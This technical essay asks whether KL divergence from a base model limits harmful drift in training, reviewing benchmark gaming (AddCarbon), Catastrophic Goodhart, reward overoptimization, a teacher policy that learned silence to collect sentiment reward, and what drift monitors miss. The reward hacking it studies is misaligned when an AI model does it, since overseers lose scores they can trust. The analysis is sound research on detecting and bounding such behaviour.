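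In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) showed how to game these scores. Their program, AddCarbon, inserts one carbon atom at a random place in a training molecule's text notation and returns the result if it is a valid molecule outside the training set. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of their work, calls the program practically useless. Its table lists the program's scores beside those of the original baselines and converts the scores back into approximate distances with the formulas of Brown and colleagues.

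| Generator | Novelty | KL score | KL per property (nats) | FCD score | FCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random training molecules | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.929 | 0.37 |
| LSTM (neural network) | 0.912 | 0.991 | 0.009 | 0.913 | 0.46 |
| AddCarbon | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.871 | 0.69 |
| VAE (neural network) | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.863 | 0.74 |
| Graph MCTS (tree search) | 0.994 | 0.522 | 0.65 | 0.015 | 21 |

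AddCarbon never returns a training molecule, so if the training set is the reference distribution, the total variation is 1 and KL(π‖π0) over whole molecules is infinite. Yet the benchmark gives 0.018 nats per property. An extra carbon atom, with its hydrogens, typically adds about 14 units to a molecular weight in the hundreds and often leaves the number of rings unchanged. The novelty score does not help, because it is based only on exact matches, so a molecule with one added atom counts as completely new. Theis and colleagues had described a similar problem with images. Researchers used to check for memorised training images by finding each generated image's nearest neighbour in the training set, but shifting an image by two pixels was enough to change its nearest neighbour.

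Converting the distances to scores between 0 and 1 made the problem slightly worse. *SmileyLlama*, a paper on adapting a language model to chemistry, points out that the exponential used in the conversion compresses the distances. AddCarbon's FCD score of 0.871 looks close to the 0.929 of real training molecules, but its FCD is nearly twice theirs. The trick wouldn't have been obvious from the raw distances either, because the VAE, a genuine generative model, had an even larger FCD.

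Renz and colleagues recommend reporting the likelihood that a model assigns to real molecules it hasn't trained on. AddCarbon would do badly on this test, since it can produce few molecules that differ from its training set by more than one atom. But likelihood measures divergence in the direction KL(π0‖π), so the noise argument applies. If a generator ran AddCarbon 99% of the time and a good model 1% of the time, its log-likelihood would be at most 4.6 nats per molecule lower than the good model's. Measuring how similar each output is to its nearest training molecule would catch this mixture, if the similarity measure ignores small edits.

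Nothing has fully replaced the GuacaMol scores. *SELFIES and the future of molecular string representations* (2022) notes that placing carbon atoms at random does well on distribution matching, and calls for new benchmarks. *A Systematic Evaluation of Molecule Generation Models for De Novo Drug Design* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 82 methods, still lists GuacaMol first among the evaluation benchmarks. The newer benchmarks on its list measure other things, such as how few evaluations an optimizer needs to find high-scoring molecules (PMO) and whether a molecule's three-dimensional position against a protein is physically plausible (PoseBusters).

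Researchers have instead added checks alongside the old scores. *From In Silico to In Vitro* (2025) uses distribution metrics as the second of three evaluation layers, which are ordered by relevance to drug design. *Higher-Order Molecular Grammars for Generative and Foundation Models in Chemistry* (2026) still uses the FCD as a main metric but warns against interpreting it alone. *Beyond Flat Walks* (2026) reports a separate evaluation of only novel molecules. If it also counts a molecule as novel whenever there is no exact match, this restriction would exclude none of AddCarbon's molecules, because all of them count as novel.

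*Sample Efficient Generative Molecular Optimization with Joint Self-Improvement* (2026) includes checks that are better suited to detecting near-copies. It reports how similar each method's molecules are to the nearest training molecules, and what share of them have a new scaffold (the rings and the links between them). Adding a carbon atom to a side chain leaves the scaffold unchanged, so the second check would catch many of AddCarbon's molecules, though not those with the extra atom in a ring. In the paper's comparison of optimization methods, the method with the highest FCD did not produce the molecules least similar to the training set.

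## Does a small true KL divergence mean that nothing important has changed?

If the exact sequence-level KL divergence from the original base model is small on the right prompts, its value limits how common any rare behaviour can have become. The limit is loose, however, and doesn't reflect how much the behaviour matters. The divergence also measures only distance from the base model, which may itself allow behaviour that nobody wants.

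### How common a rare event can become

Let E be any kind of reply, such as one that recommends a dangerous dose. Call its probability q under the base model and p under the optimized policy. Sorting replies into E and everything else can't increase the divergence, so

KL(π‖π0) ≥ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The right-hand side equals p ln(1/q) + (1 − p) ln[1/(1 − q)] minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The middle term is never negative and the entropy is at most ln 2, which gives a simpler bound:

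π(E) ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln[1/π0(E)]

The table applies both inequalities to an event E that the base model produces once in a billion replies. A model reaches the values in the last column by raising the probability of E and keeping all other proportions unchanged.

| KL in nats | Simple bound on π(E) | Largest π(E) that is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.4% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 8.2% | 5.9% |
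| 10 | 52% | 52% |

The simple bound is nearly exact at 10 nats but far too high for small readings, because the ln 2 term remains even when the KL is zero. Solving the first inequality numerically gives a better bound there. Even the exact values allow a rare event to become much more common. Before any drift, a service that answers a million requests a day would produce the event about once in three years. After a drift of 0.01 nats, the service could produce it 800 times a day.

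The probability that a given KL divergence allows for an event depends on the event's base probability only through its logarithm. If the event were a billion times rarer still, 1 nat would allow roughly half as much probability. A finite KL rules the event out completely only when the base model gives it a probability of exactly zero, because the policy must then do the same. This rarely applies to language models sampled without truncation, since they give almost every text some probability.

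### Unlimited reward for almost no divergence

The event bound does not account for how much an event matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how much the mean proxy reward can rise even when the KL divergence is small. In the paper, the proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a reply and X is the error in the reward. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has a mean proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the base model below ε.

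One can construct such a policy by choosing a high threshold t, raising the total probability of replies that score above t to c/t, and keeping the relative probabilities of replies on each side of t unchanged. The replies above t each score more than t, so together they add about c or more to the mean. The KL is at most about (c/t) ln[1/π0(U > t)]. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks towards zero as t rises.

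For example, suppose the base model's replies score above t with probability t^(−2), for every t of at least 1. A score above 10^6 then has a probability of 10^(−12). Raising this to 10^(−5) adds at least 10 to the mean score, and the KL is

10^(−5) ln(10^(−5)/10^(−12)) + (1 − 10^(−5)) ln(1 − 10^(−5)) ≈ 0.00016 − 0.00001 = 0.00015 nats

A higher threshold gives an even larger increase in the mean per nat of KL divergence. Raising the probability of a score above 10^9 to 10^(−3) adds at least a million to the mean, with a KL divergence of 0.034 nats.

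Such a policy may be no more useful than the base model. In the first case, all but one reply in 100,000 still follow the old distribution. Kwa and colleagues prove that if utility is not heavy-tailed, its mean returns to the base model's value as the KL goes to zero. They call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

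The Donsker–Varadhan bound shows how tightly KL holds a light-tailed quantity. Let V be normally distributed under the base model with standard deviation σ, and set f(y) = λV(y) in the bound. The KL is then at least λ times the shift in the mean, minus λ²σ²/2, and the best choice of λ gives

shift in the mean of V ≤ σ √(2 KL)

At a KL of 0.00015 nats, the mean utility can move by at most 0.017 standard deviations. This limit grows with the square root of the KL, and Bai and colleagues saw the same relationship between their chatbot's reward and its KL.

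The same construction applies to harm, without a reward model. If one reply in 100,000 causes a loss of 10^6 units, the average loss is 10 units per reply, but the KL divergence can still be only 0.00015 nats. A small divergence therefore limits the average of an outcome only when extreme outcomes are very rare under the base model, or when the outcome has an upper limit.

### How likely is this in practice?

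Optimizing an imperfect reward can still help when its errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error X and the true utility V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the utility of the best policy under a KL penalty grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

Independence is a strong assumption, but weaker assumptions that seem sufficient are not enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the utility V has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The reward is then unbiased at every level of utility, and all the tails are light. Yet nearly all extremely high rewards come from replies with middling utility and a large error, so extreme selection on the reward leaves V no higher than 1.

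Selecting replies by score can also fail to raise utility when the score's error is heavy-tailed. Suppose a system draws replies from the base model and keeps only those that score above t. If utility has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error, the mean utility of the kept replies returns to the base model's value as t rises, because an extreme error is by far the most likely cause of a very high score. If the probability of scoring above t is t^(−2), a threshold of 10^6 gives a very large KL divergence of 27.6 nats, with almost no change in mean utility.

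Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 replies written by a Llama chat model. The scores for the Llama replies looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous.

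Sampling seldom reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. A policy that used it for 1% of its replies would gain only about 0.026 in mean reward at a KL of 13.35 nats. Choosing the best of the Llama model's ordinary replies would gain far more at the same KL. A stronger search could still find a sequence that raises reward more at that KL, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the error in the reward is also light-tailed.

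The theorem also proves only that bad policies with a tiny KL exist. Kwa and colleagues point out that these are one family of high-scoring policies among others, and that the reward and the KL are more likely to grow together in ordinary training. To reach a bad policy, training would first have to find the extreme replies. In the example with the t^(−2) tail, producing one would take about 10^12 samples from the base model, and the highest reward logged for that batch would then be over a million. Logging the highest reward in each batch takes almost no extra work, so any dashboard should include it beside the largest log-ratio.

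Kwa and colleagues are more worried about systems that hold the KL at a fixed value. They describe a policy that can adjust the quality of its replies, how often it exploits errors in the reward, and how extreme those exploits are. Once the exploits supply most of the reward, letting quality fall reduces the reward only a little, and it leaves room for more extreme exploits at the same KL.

A bounded reward rules out this form of the problem. If the score is 0 or 1, as with a program's pass-or-fail check, its mean can't rise by more than the total variation distance, which is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality. But the consequences can still be unbounded. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose profits and losses are heavy-tailed. If the developer clips the reward to a fixed range, the agent has no reason to avoid enormous losses.

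### Close to the base model, far from the people it imitates

A drift monitor measures distance from the base model, but people usually trust the behaviour the base model was meant to imitate. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, point out that being close to the base model doesn't guarantee being close to that behaviour, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality (the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour).

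Suppose human advisers never ask a client for a password, a model trained on their conversations does so in 0.1% of replies, and reinforcement learning raises the share to 5%. If nothing else differs, the three divergences are:

| Divergence | Nats |
|---|---|
| KL(advisers‖base model) | 0.001 |
| KL(optimized policy‖base model) | 0.15 |
| KL(optimized policy‖advisers) | infinite |

Training a model to predict text reduces the first of these, and a KL penalty limits the second, but neither limits the third.

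Cohen and colleagues argue that a good predictor should keep some probability on behaviour its demonstrators would never show, so more training data may not remove the leftover 0.1%. Their argument concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data. An explanation that takes L bits to write as a program starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so simpler explanations start with more weight.

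Any explanation of how the demonstrators behave can be changed to "the same, until event E happens, and then whatever earns the most reward". The change adds Δ bits to the program, so the new explanation starts with 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the old one. Until E happens, both explanations fit the data equally well, so their relative weight stays the same. When E happens, the predictor therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ).

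Switching to this behaviour adds at most about Δ ln 2 nats to a policy's KL divergence from the base model. If Δ is 20 bits, that is about 14 nats in total, however long the behaviour continues. The length Δ depends on how simple E and the reward are, not on how decent the demonstrators were. More data helps only because simple events occur in it, which leaves more complex ones still to come. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

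### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The base model wrote the student's side of a conversation, and a policy trained with reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. After each reply from the student, the policy received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each episode lasted 256 tokens. The policy's architecture enforced a limit on the total KL from the base model over the episode, either 10 or 20 nats.

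The trained teachers drifted towards saying nothing, and the student then tended to say nothing too. The classifier rated an empty reply as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5, and shorter exchanges left room for more replies, so silence on both sides increased the total reward. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty replies. After those, the base model also assigned a high probability to continued silence, so further empty replies added little divergence. A limit of 20 nats also allowed the policy to switch from double to single line spacing, which fitted in still more rewards.

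GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts in pairs. It judged the base model's teacher better than the 10-nat teacher in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat teacher in 88.7%. It judged the 10-nat teacher better than the 20-nat teacher in 82.3%.

The per-token averages here are at most 0.04 and 0.08 nats, which look small on a training curve. Longer episodes with the same total budget lowered these averages further but did not make the silence less frequent, and with the 20-nat budget it became more frequent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think in terms of total KL, and the experiment supports this conclusion.

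By the ln n arithmetic, a total of 10 nats is enough to make a one-in-22,000 behaviour happen every time, so these totals are not small. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the policy was more than 10 nats from human conversation while staying within 10 nats of the model that imitates it. That inference is rough, since the 10-nat teacher was silent only part of the time, but it illustrates with a real model that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

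No real model performs Solomonoff induction, which is uncomputable. Cohen and colleagues call this the main limitation of their negative results, but they argue that the idealization represents very careful, open-minded reasoning, so its failure should make us wary as real predictors become more careful. The experiment supports part of their argument, since the base model assigned some probability to a simple, unhumanlike pattern and the policy learned to produce it. But it doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing behaviour is simple because it maximizes reward, since silence happened to be both simple and highly rewarded under a crude reward function. The theorem also contains a constant of unknown size, so we can't use it to set a safe KL limit in nats for any actual model.

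### A more cautious reference model

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of the most plausible models of the demonstrators' behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.001, the imitator uses 0.001. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability.

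If the true description of the demonstrators is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they would. Every log-ratio against it is then at least as large as the log-ratio against the demonstrators, so

KL(π‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π‖demonstrators)

A small measured divergence from this reference implies a small divergence from the people. For any error rate δ, a large enough set of candidates contains the true description at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the true description was among the original candidates.

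Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set, but they hesitate to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models could all miss the same thing. The imitator must also ask for help, though less and less often, because the sum over all time of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite. A policy kept close to human behaviour may lose some of the ability to outperform humans.

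### Measures that respond more to rare changes

Another response is to keep the base model as the reference but replace KL with a different measure. Total variation would be worse than KL, because it measures only how much probability moves, regardless of how rare the favoured replies were under the base model. Cohen and colleagues prove that the best policy under a limit on total variation raises the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even if the base model is perfectly trustworthy.

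The chi-squared divergence errs in the other direction. It averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π‖π0) = E_π[π(y)/π0(y)] − 1

The KL divergence in nats never exceeds χ², but χ² can be enormous when the KL is small. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an event E with probability π0(E) under the base model has probability at most π0(E) + √(χ² π0(E)) under the changed model π. If the base model gives an event a probability of one in a billion, a χ² of 1 limits its probability under π to about one in 32,000, whereas a KL of 1 nat allows it to reach 5.9%.

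The table compares four measures on three changes. In each, one kind of reply becomes more common and everything else keeps its proportions.

| Change | KL | χ² | Largest log-ratio | Replies at least 1,000 times as probable as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 10^(−12) to 10^(−5) | 0.00015 | 100 | 16.1 | 0.001% |
| From 10^(−9) to 5.9% | 1.0 | 3.5 million | 17.9 | 5.9% |
| From 1% to 100% | 4.6 | 99 | 4.6 | none |

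In the first row, the heavy-tailed example, KL is very small and χ² is large. The last row could describe a chatbot that has switched to British spelling, and its χ² is almost the same. So χ² makes rare changes visible, but it is no better than KL for telling which changes matter.

The χ² divergence is more closely related to the reliability of the reward. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting a reward model's mistakes. Suppose the reward model has a root-mean-square error of s on the base model's replies. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on the policy's replies is at most s √(1 + χ²), which is 1 when s = 0.1 and χ² = 99. A small KL divergence gives no comparable guarantee, because the policy can still put much more probability on rare replies where the reward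 model is badly wrong.

The two penalties also limit individual replies differently. If rewards span a range R and the penalty has weight β, Huang and colleagues show that the best policy under a KL penalty can make a reply up to about e^(R/β) times as probable as before. Adding a χ² penalty reduces this limit to about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 and 11, up to constant factors. They add this penalty to direct preference optimization by changing one line of code.

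The χ² limit on a mean also requires the quantity to have a finite variance. A tail of t^(−2) narrowly fails this condition, so even a small χ² does not bound the mean score in that example. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) derive bounds for lighter tails, which fall at least as fast as e^(−(t/K)^θ) for some scale K and some θ > 0. When θ is below 1, these include heavy-tailed rewards for which a KL limit fails.

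Zhang and colleagues use the Rényi divergence, a family that runs from KL at order 1 through ln(1 + χ²) at order 2 to the largest log-ratio at infinite order. At a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence, the expected reward stays finite. For example, with a tail of e^(−√t), raising the probability of a score above 10^6 to 10^(−5) gives a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats, but a χ² of about 10^424. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, higher-order penalties held down extreme scores and kept the proxy closer to a better reward than a KL penalty did. The heavy tails had to be artificial because common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

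χ² is very hard to estimate, which limits its use for monitoring. Like the KL estimate, the χ² estimate is almost zero when a batch contains none of the rare replies. χ² is also hard to estimate under ordinary drift. If log-ratios are normally distributed with the 3.6-nat standard deviation of the film-review experiment, estimating 1 + χ² to within 10% takes about 42 million replies, while a thousand are enough to estimate the KL to within about 2%.

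### The share of replies with a large log-ratio

The last column of the table is easier to estimate. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, call it the coverage profile. For a chosen N, it is the probability that a reply drawn from π is at least N times as probable under π as under π0:

Cov_N = P_π[ln π(y) − ln π0(y) ≥ ln N]

KL is the mean of the log-ratio, and the coverage profile, Cov_N, describes its upper tail. An inequality similar to the event bound connects the two: Cov_N ≤ KL/ln(N/e), for N greater than e. A KL of 1 nat therefore allows at most 7.8% of replies to have become at least a million times as probable. Chen and colleagues show that some pairs of models reach this bound, though in their experiments the actual values were often far below it.

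They developed the coverage measure to explain why some pretrained models respond better than others to best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In their case, π is the distribution of the training data and π0 is the pretrained model. On a graph-reasoning task, the KL kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and for large N, coverage better predicted whether any of N attempts would succeed. The final KL also grew in proportion to sequence length, while coverage did not.

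Those results concern how well a model has learned its data, so they don't show that coverage predicts harmful drift. Coverage is still convenient for a drift monitor. Chen and colleagues note that it usually can't be computed because the probabilities of the training data are unknown, but a developer comparing two models has both sets of probabilities. The estimate is a count over the log-ratios the monitor already collects, so one extreme value can't dominate it. Plotting coverage for several values of N would distinguish a broad, mild change from a narrow, drastic one with the same KL.

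The choice of N depends on reply length. Drift of 0.05 nats per token over 200 tokens gives a typical log-ratio of 10, which would put most replies above N = 1,000.

### Divergence over the states an agent visits

Small changes to a policy's actions can add up over many steps to a quite different outcome. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example in which a policy chooses insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has nearly the same distribution of doses as the base policy, but the patient's glucose level moves far outside the healthy range.

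They therefore recommend comparing occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state, or in each combination of state and action, with a discount factor γ that gives later steps less weight. Their main theorem uses χ² between occupancy measures. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and measure changes in each reward in its own standard deviations under that policy. Then

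gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 with χ² = 4 means the true reward must have risen by at least 1 standard deviation. With the same gain and χ² = 16, the bound is −0.5, so the true reward may have fallen. Unlike the other results in this section, this one directly relates a divergence to whether a change is an improvement. But using it requires knowing r, and developers use a proxy because they can't measure the true reward widely.

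Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with several penalties, each at many strengths. The table gives the median true reward in the glucose simulator, in thousands, for each penalty at its best strength.

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy, no training | −72.6 |
| No penalty | −599.0 |
| KL between actions | −73.4 |
| χ² between actions | −74.8 |
| KL between states and actions visited | −48.9 |
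| χ² between states and actions visited | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

The choice between KL and χ² mattered far less here than what the penalty compared. Penalties that compared only actions gave no improvement over the base policy, while penalties that compared the states and actions visited came close to the results of training on the true reward. In the language model experiment, which used a larger reward model as the true reward, the score was 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with χ², compared with 16.37 for the base model and 9.16 for training without a penalty.

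The glucose example seems to contradict the chain rule for KL divergence. The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so the environment's probabilities cancel from the log-ratio. The KL between two policies' complete histories is therefore the expected sum of the KLs between their action distributions at each step. Since the current state is a function of the history, the KL between the policies' state distributions can't exceed that sum.

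A small average KL per step can add up to a large KL over many steps. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 independent adjustments, each with a standard deviation of 1, and drift moves the mean of each adjustment by 0.1. If the final state is the total of these adjustments, its mean shifts by 100, or about 3.2 standard deviations. The KL is only 0.005 nats per step, but it sums to 5 nats, which is also the KL between the two distributions of the final state, so the summed KL captures the whole shift.

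Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true reward. But the penalty in that theorem is multiplied by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, which turns the sum over steps into a weighted average per step. Their counterexample relies on making γ close to 1. For language models, they show that without this multiplier, the KL between occupancy measures equals the discounted sum of the action KLs. This is because each text can arise from only one sequence of tokens, so the state determines every earlier action. For a chatbot that writes single replies, a KL over states would therefore add nothing to the sequence-level KL.

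The factor doesn't explain the poor results for action penalties in the glucose experiment, because a constant factor only rescales the penalty and the researchers tried many strengths. A more likely cause is that the summed KL can be much larger than the divergence between states. Many differences between actions have no lasting effect, and a penalty strong enough to prevent harmful differences also blocks useful ones. Similarly, a software agent that edits files in a different order from the base model but produces the same code could have a large summed KL, even though the KL between the final states of the code is near zero.

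For agents that use tools, a measure over states could therefore give fewer false alarms than the summed KL, but it is harder to obtain. Laidlaw and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish the states and actions of the two policies, so their measure is subject to the errors of classifier-based estimates. Kwa and colleagues point out that a KL over states also has the same weakness with heavy-tailed errors as a KL over replies.

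## Do divergence readings track loss of quality in practice?

Within a single training setup, KL divergence from the base model often tracks loss of quality closely. The relationship is much weaker across different tasks, training methods or rewards. In one recent set of experiments, lower KL was associated with less honest reasoning.

### Reward that rises and then falls

Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used its labels for 100,000 pairs of replies to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies, through reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and scored the resulting replies with the gold model.

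The gold score rose at first and then fell. With d = √KL(π‖π0), two formulas describe the gain R over the base model:

- best-of-n: R = d (α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They report that the formulas predict accurately, though the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near zero, where its slope is infinite.

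By these formulas, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The table shows how much of the peak gain remains at other KL values.

| KL, as a multiple of its value at the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 8 | −234% | −11% |

Both curves are fairly flat around the peak, so a KL limit that is wrong by a factor of two reduces quality only slightly. With a limit eight times too high, both methods can end up worse than the base model.

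In these experiments, KL rose steadily during reinforcement learning and the proxy score kept growing roughly in line with √KL, so a developer who sees only those two curves can't tell whether the gold score has peaked. The experiments also use the gold model as a stand-in for people, so they leave out any harm from a mismatch between the labels and what people want.

### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL

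Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the base model, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the previous step's policy, and without a penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

They also note that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. If we group replies by their proxy score, the total KL is the KL between the two distributions of scores plus the average KL within each group. Best-of-n selects replies only by score, so the second part is zero. Reinforcement learning can change both parts. Suppose it also makes the model open every reply with a phrase that the base model used once in 1,000 replies, and that the phrase affects neither reward model's score. This adds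 6.9 nats to the KL.

Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning looked more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of against KL. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores, but its gold score peaked higher. They conclude that KL should not be used to compare how strongly different algorithms have optimized a model.

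### Later tests of the curves

*Direct alignment* methods, such as direct preference optimization, need no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured their quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the replies. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results therefore support the claim that quality rises and then falls as √KL grows, but they don't favour either formula.

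How much KL is useful also depends on how much preference data the reward model has learned from. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for an idealized case in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL of at most K nats, the gain in true reward satisfies

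gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all replies that suit a given prompt. The first limit, σ√(2K), is the one that the Donsker–Varadhan bound gives for any normally distributed quantity. The second comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and they carry no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than to pick the best of those 2pM replies, and the best of m normally distributed rewards is on average at most σ√(2 ln(1 + m)) above the mean.

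Once the KL divergence K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), where M is the number of comparisons, more KL can't raise the limit. If p is 1, this threshold is 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only about 6 nats. The theorem explains why gains stop but not why the true reward then falls, which depends on how the reward model scores replies unlike those in its data.

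Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) had an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for ln M and only 0.803 for √M. With noisy labels, ln M fit slightly better than √(ln M) for this proxy. The evidence for slow, roughly logarithmic growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

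The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of base-model replies that imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Neither method trains a policy, so neither includes the extra KL that reinforcement learning produces through changes unrelated to reward. A KL limit of ln(1 + 2pM) nats would therefore probably be too strict for an actual training run.

### Forgetting and the KL on a new task

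Training a model on a new task can make it worse at things it could do before, which researchers call forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the KL measured on the new task's prompts predicts how much a model forgets. Such a predictor would be useful because nobody can test all of a large model's old abilities. They used KL(π0‖π), the opposite direction from the KL in most training curves.

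Their most detailed evidence comes from a small network trained to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone, accepting any even number as the answer for an even digit and any odd number for an odd one. They then measured how much worse it had become at classifying clothing. Many different sets of answers are correct on this task, so a successful model can end up close to the base model or far from it.

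Some runs used reinforcement learning, and others used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate given answers. When the researchers plotted forgetting against KL(π0‖π), both kinds of run fell on the same curve, with an R² of 0.96. The usual direction, KL(π‖π0), gave an R² of 0.93, and total variation gave 0.80. Measures of change in the network's weights or internal activations reached at most 0.58.

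Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out the set of correct answers with the smallest KL from the base model. Supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers deliberately changed the KL and the forgetting changed with it.

"RL's Razor" reports experiments in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with dozens of different settings, and then tested on six unrelated benchmarks. KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, predicted the loss of accuracy on those benchmarks with an R² of 0.71. The paper attributes part of the unexplained variation to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy. It doesn't explain why a larger KL on the new task should damage old abilities, and it doesn't test the relationship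 on frontier models.

### A weaker relationship across tasks

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but KL predicted forgetting less well. They trained two small models on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, using reinforcement learning, supervised training on a larger model's answers, and supervised training on the model's own correct answers. Across all 18 runs, the correlation between KL(π0‖π) and the average accuracy lost on other tasks was 0.52 (R² = 0.27).

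The table shows the range of their results for each training task. The last column gives the correlation within each task, calculated from the same published figures.

| Training task | Reinforcement learning: KL | Points lost | Supervised: KL | Points lost | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 1.5 to 2.6 | 0.6 to 1.6 | 25 to 61 | 3.0 to 26.2 | 0.75 |
| General knowledge | 0.4 to 4.1 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 3.0 to 48 | 11.9 to 34.6 | 0.90 |
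| Countdown | 35 to 71 | −0.6 to 0.9 | 797 to 1,255 | 19.5 to 29.5 | 0.90 |

The correlation is much higher within each task than across all three, because a KL that is harmless on Countdown would be very large on the other tasks. Differences in reply length may explain some of this, since the KL of a whole reply grows with the number of tokens.

Even the correlations within a task mostly reflect the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised training, and each comes from only six runs. Reinforcement learning had the lowest KL and the least forgetting every time. But a developer who chose between the two kinds of supervised training by picking the one with the smaller KL would have ended up with more forgetting in four of six combinations of model and task.

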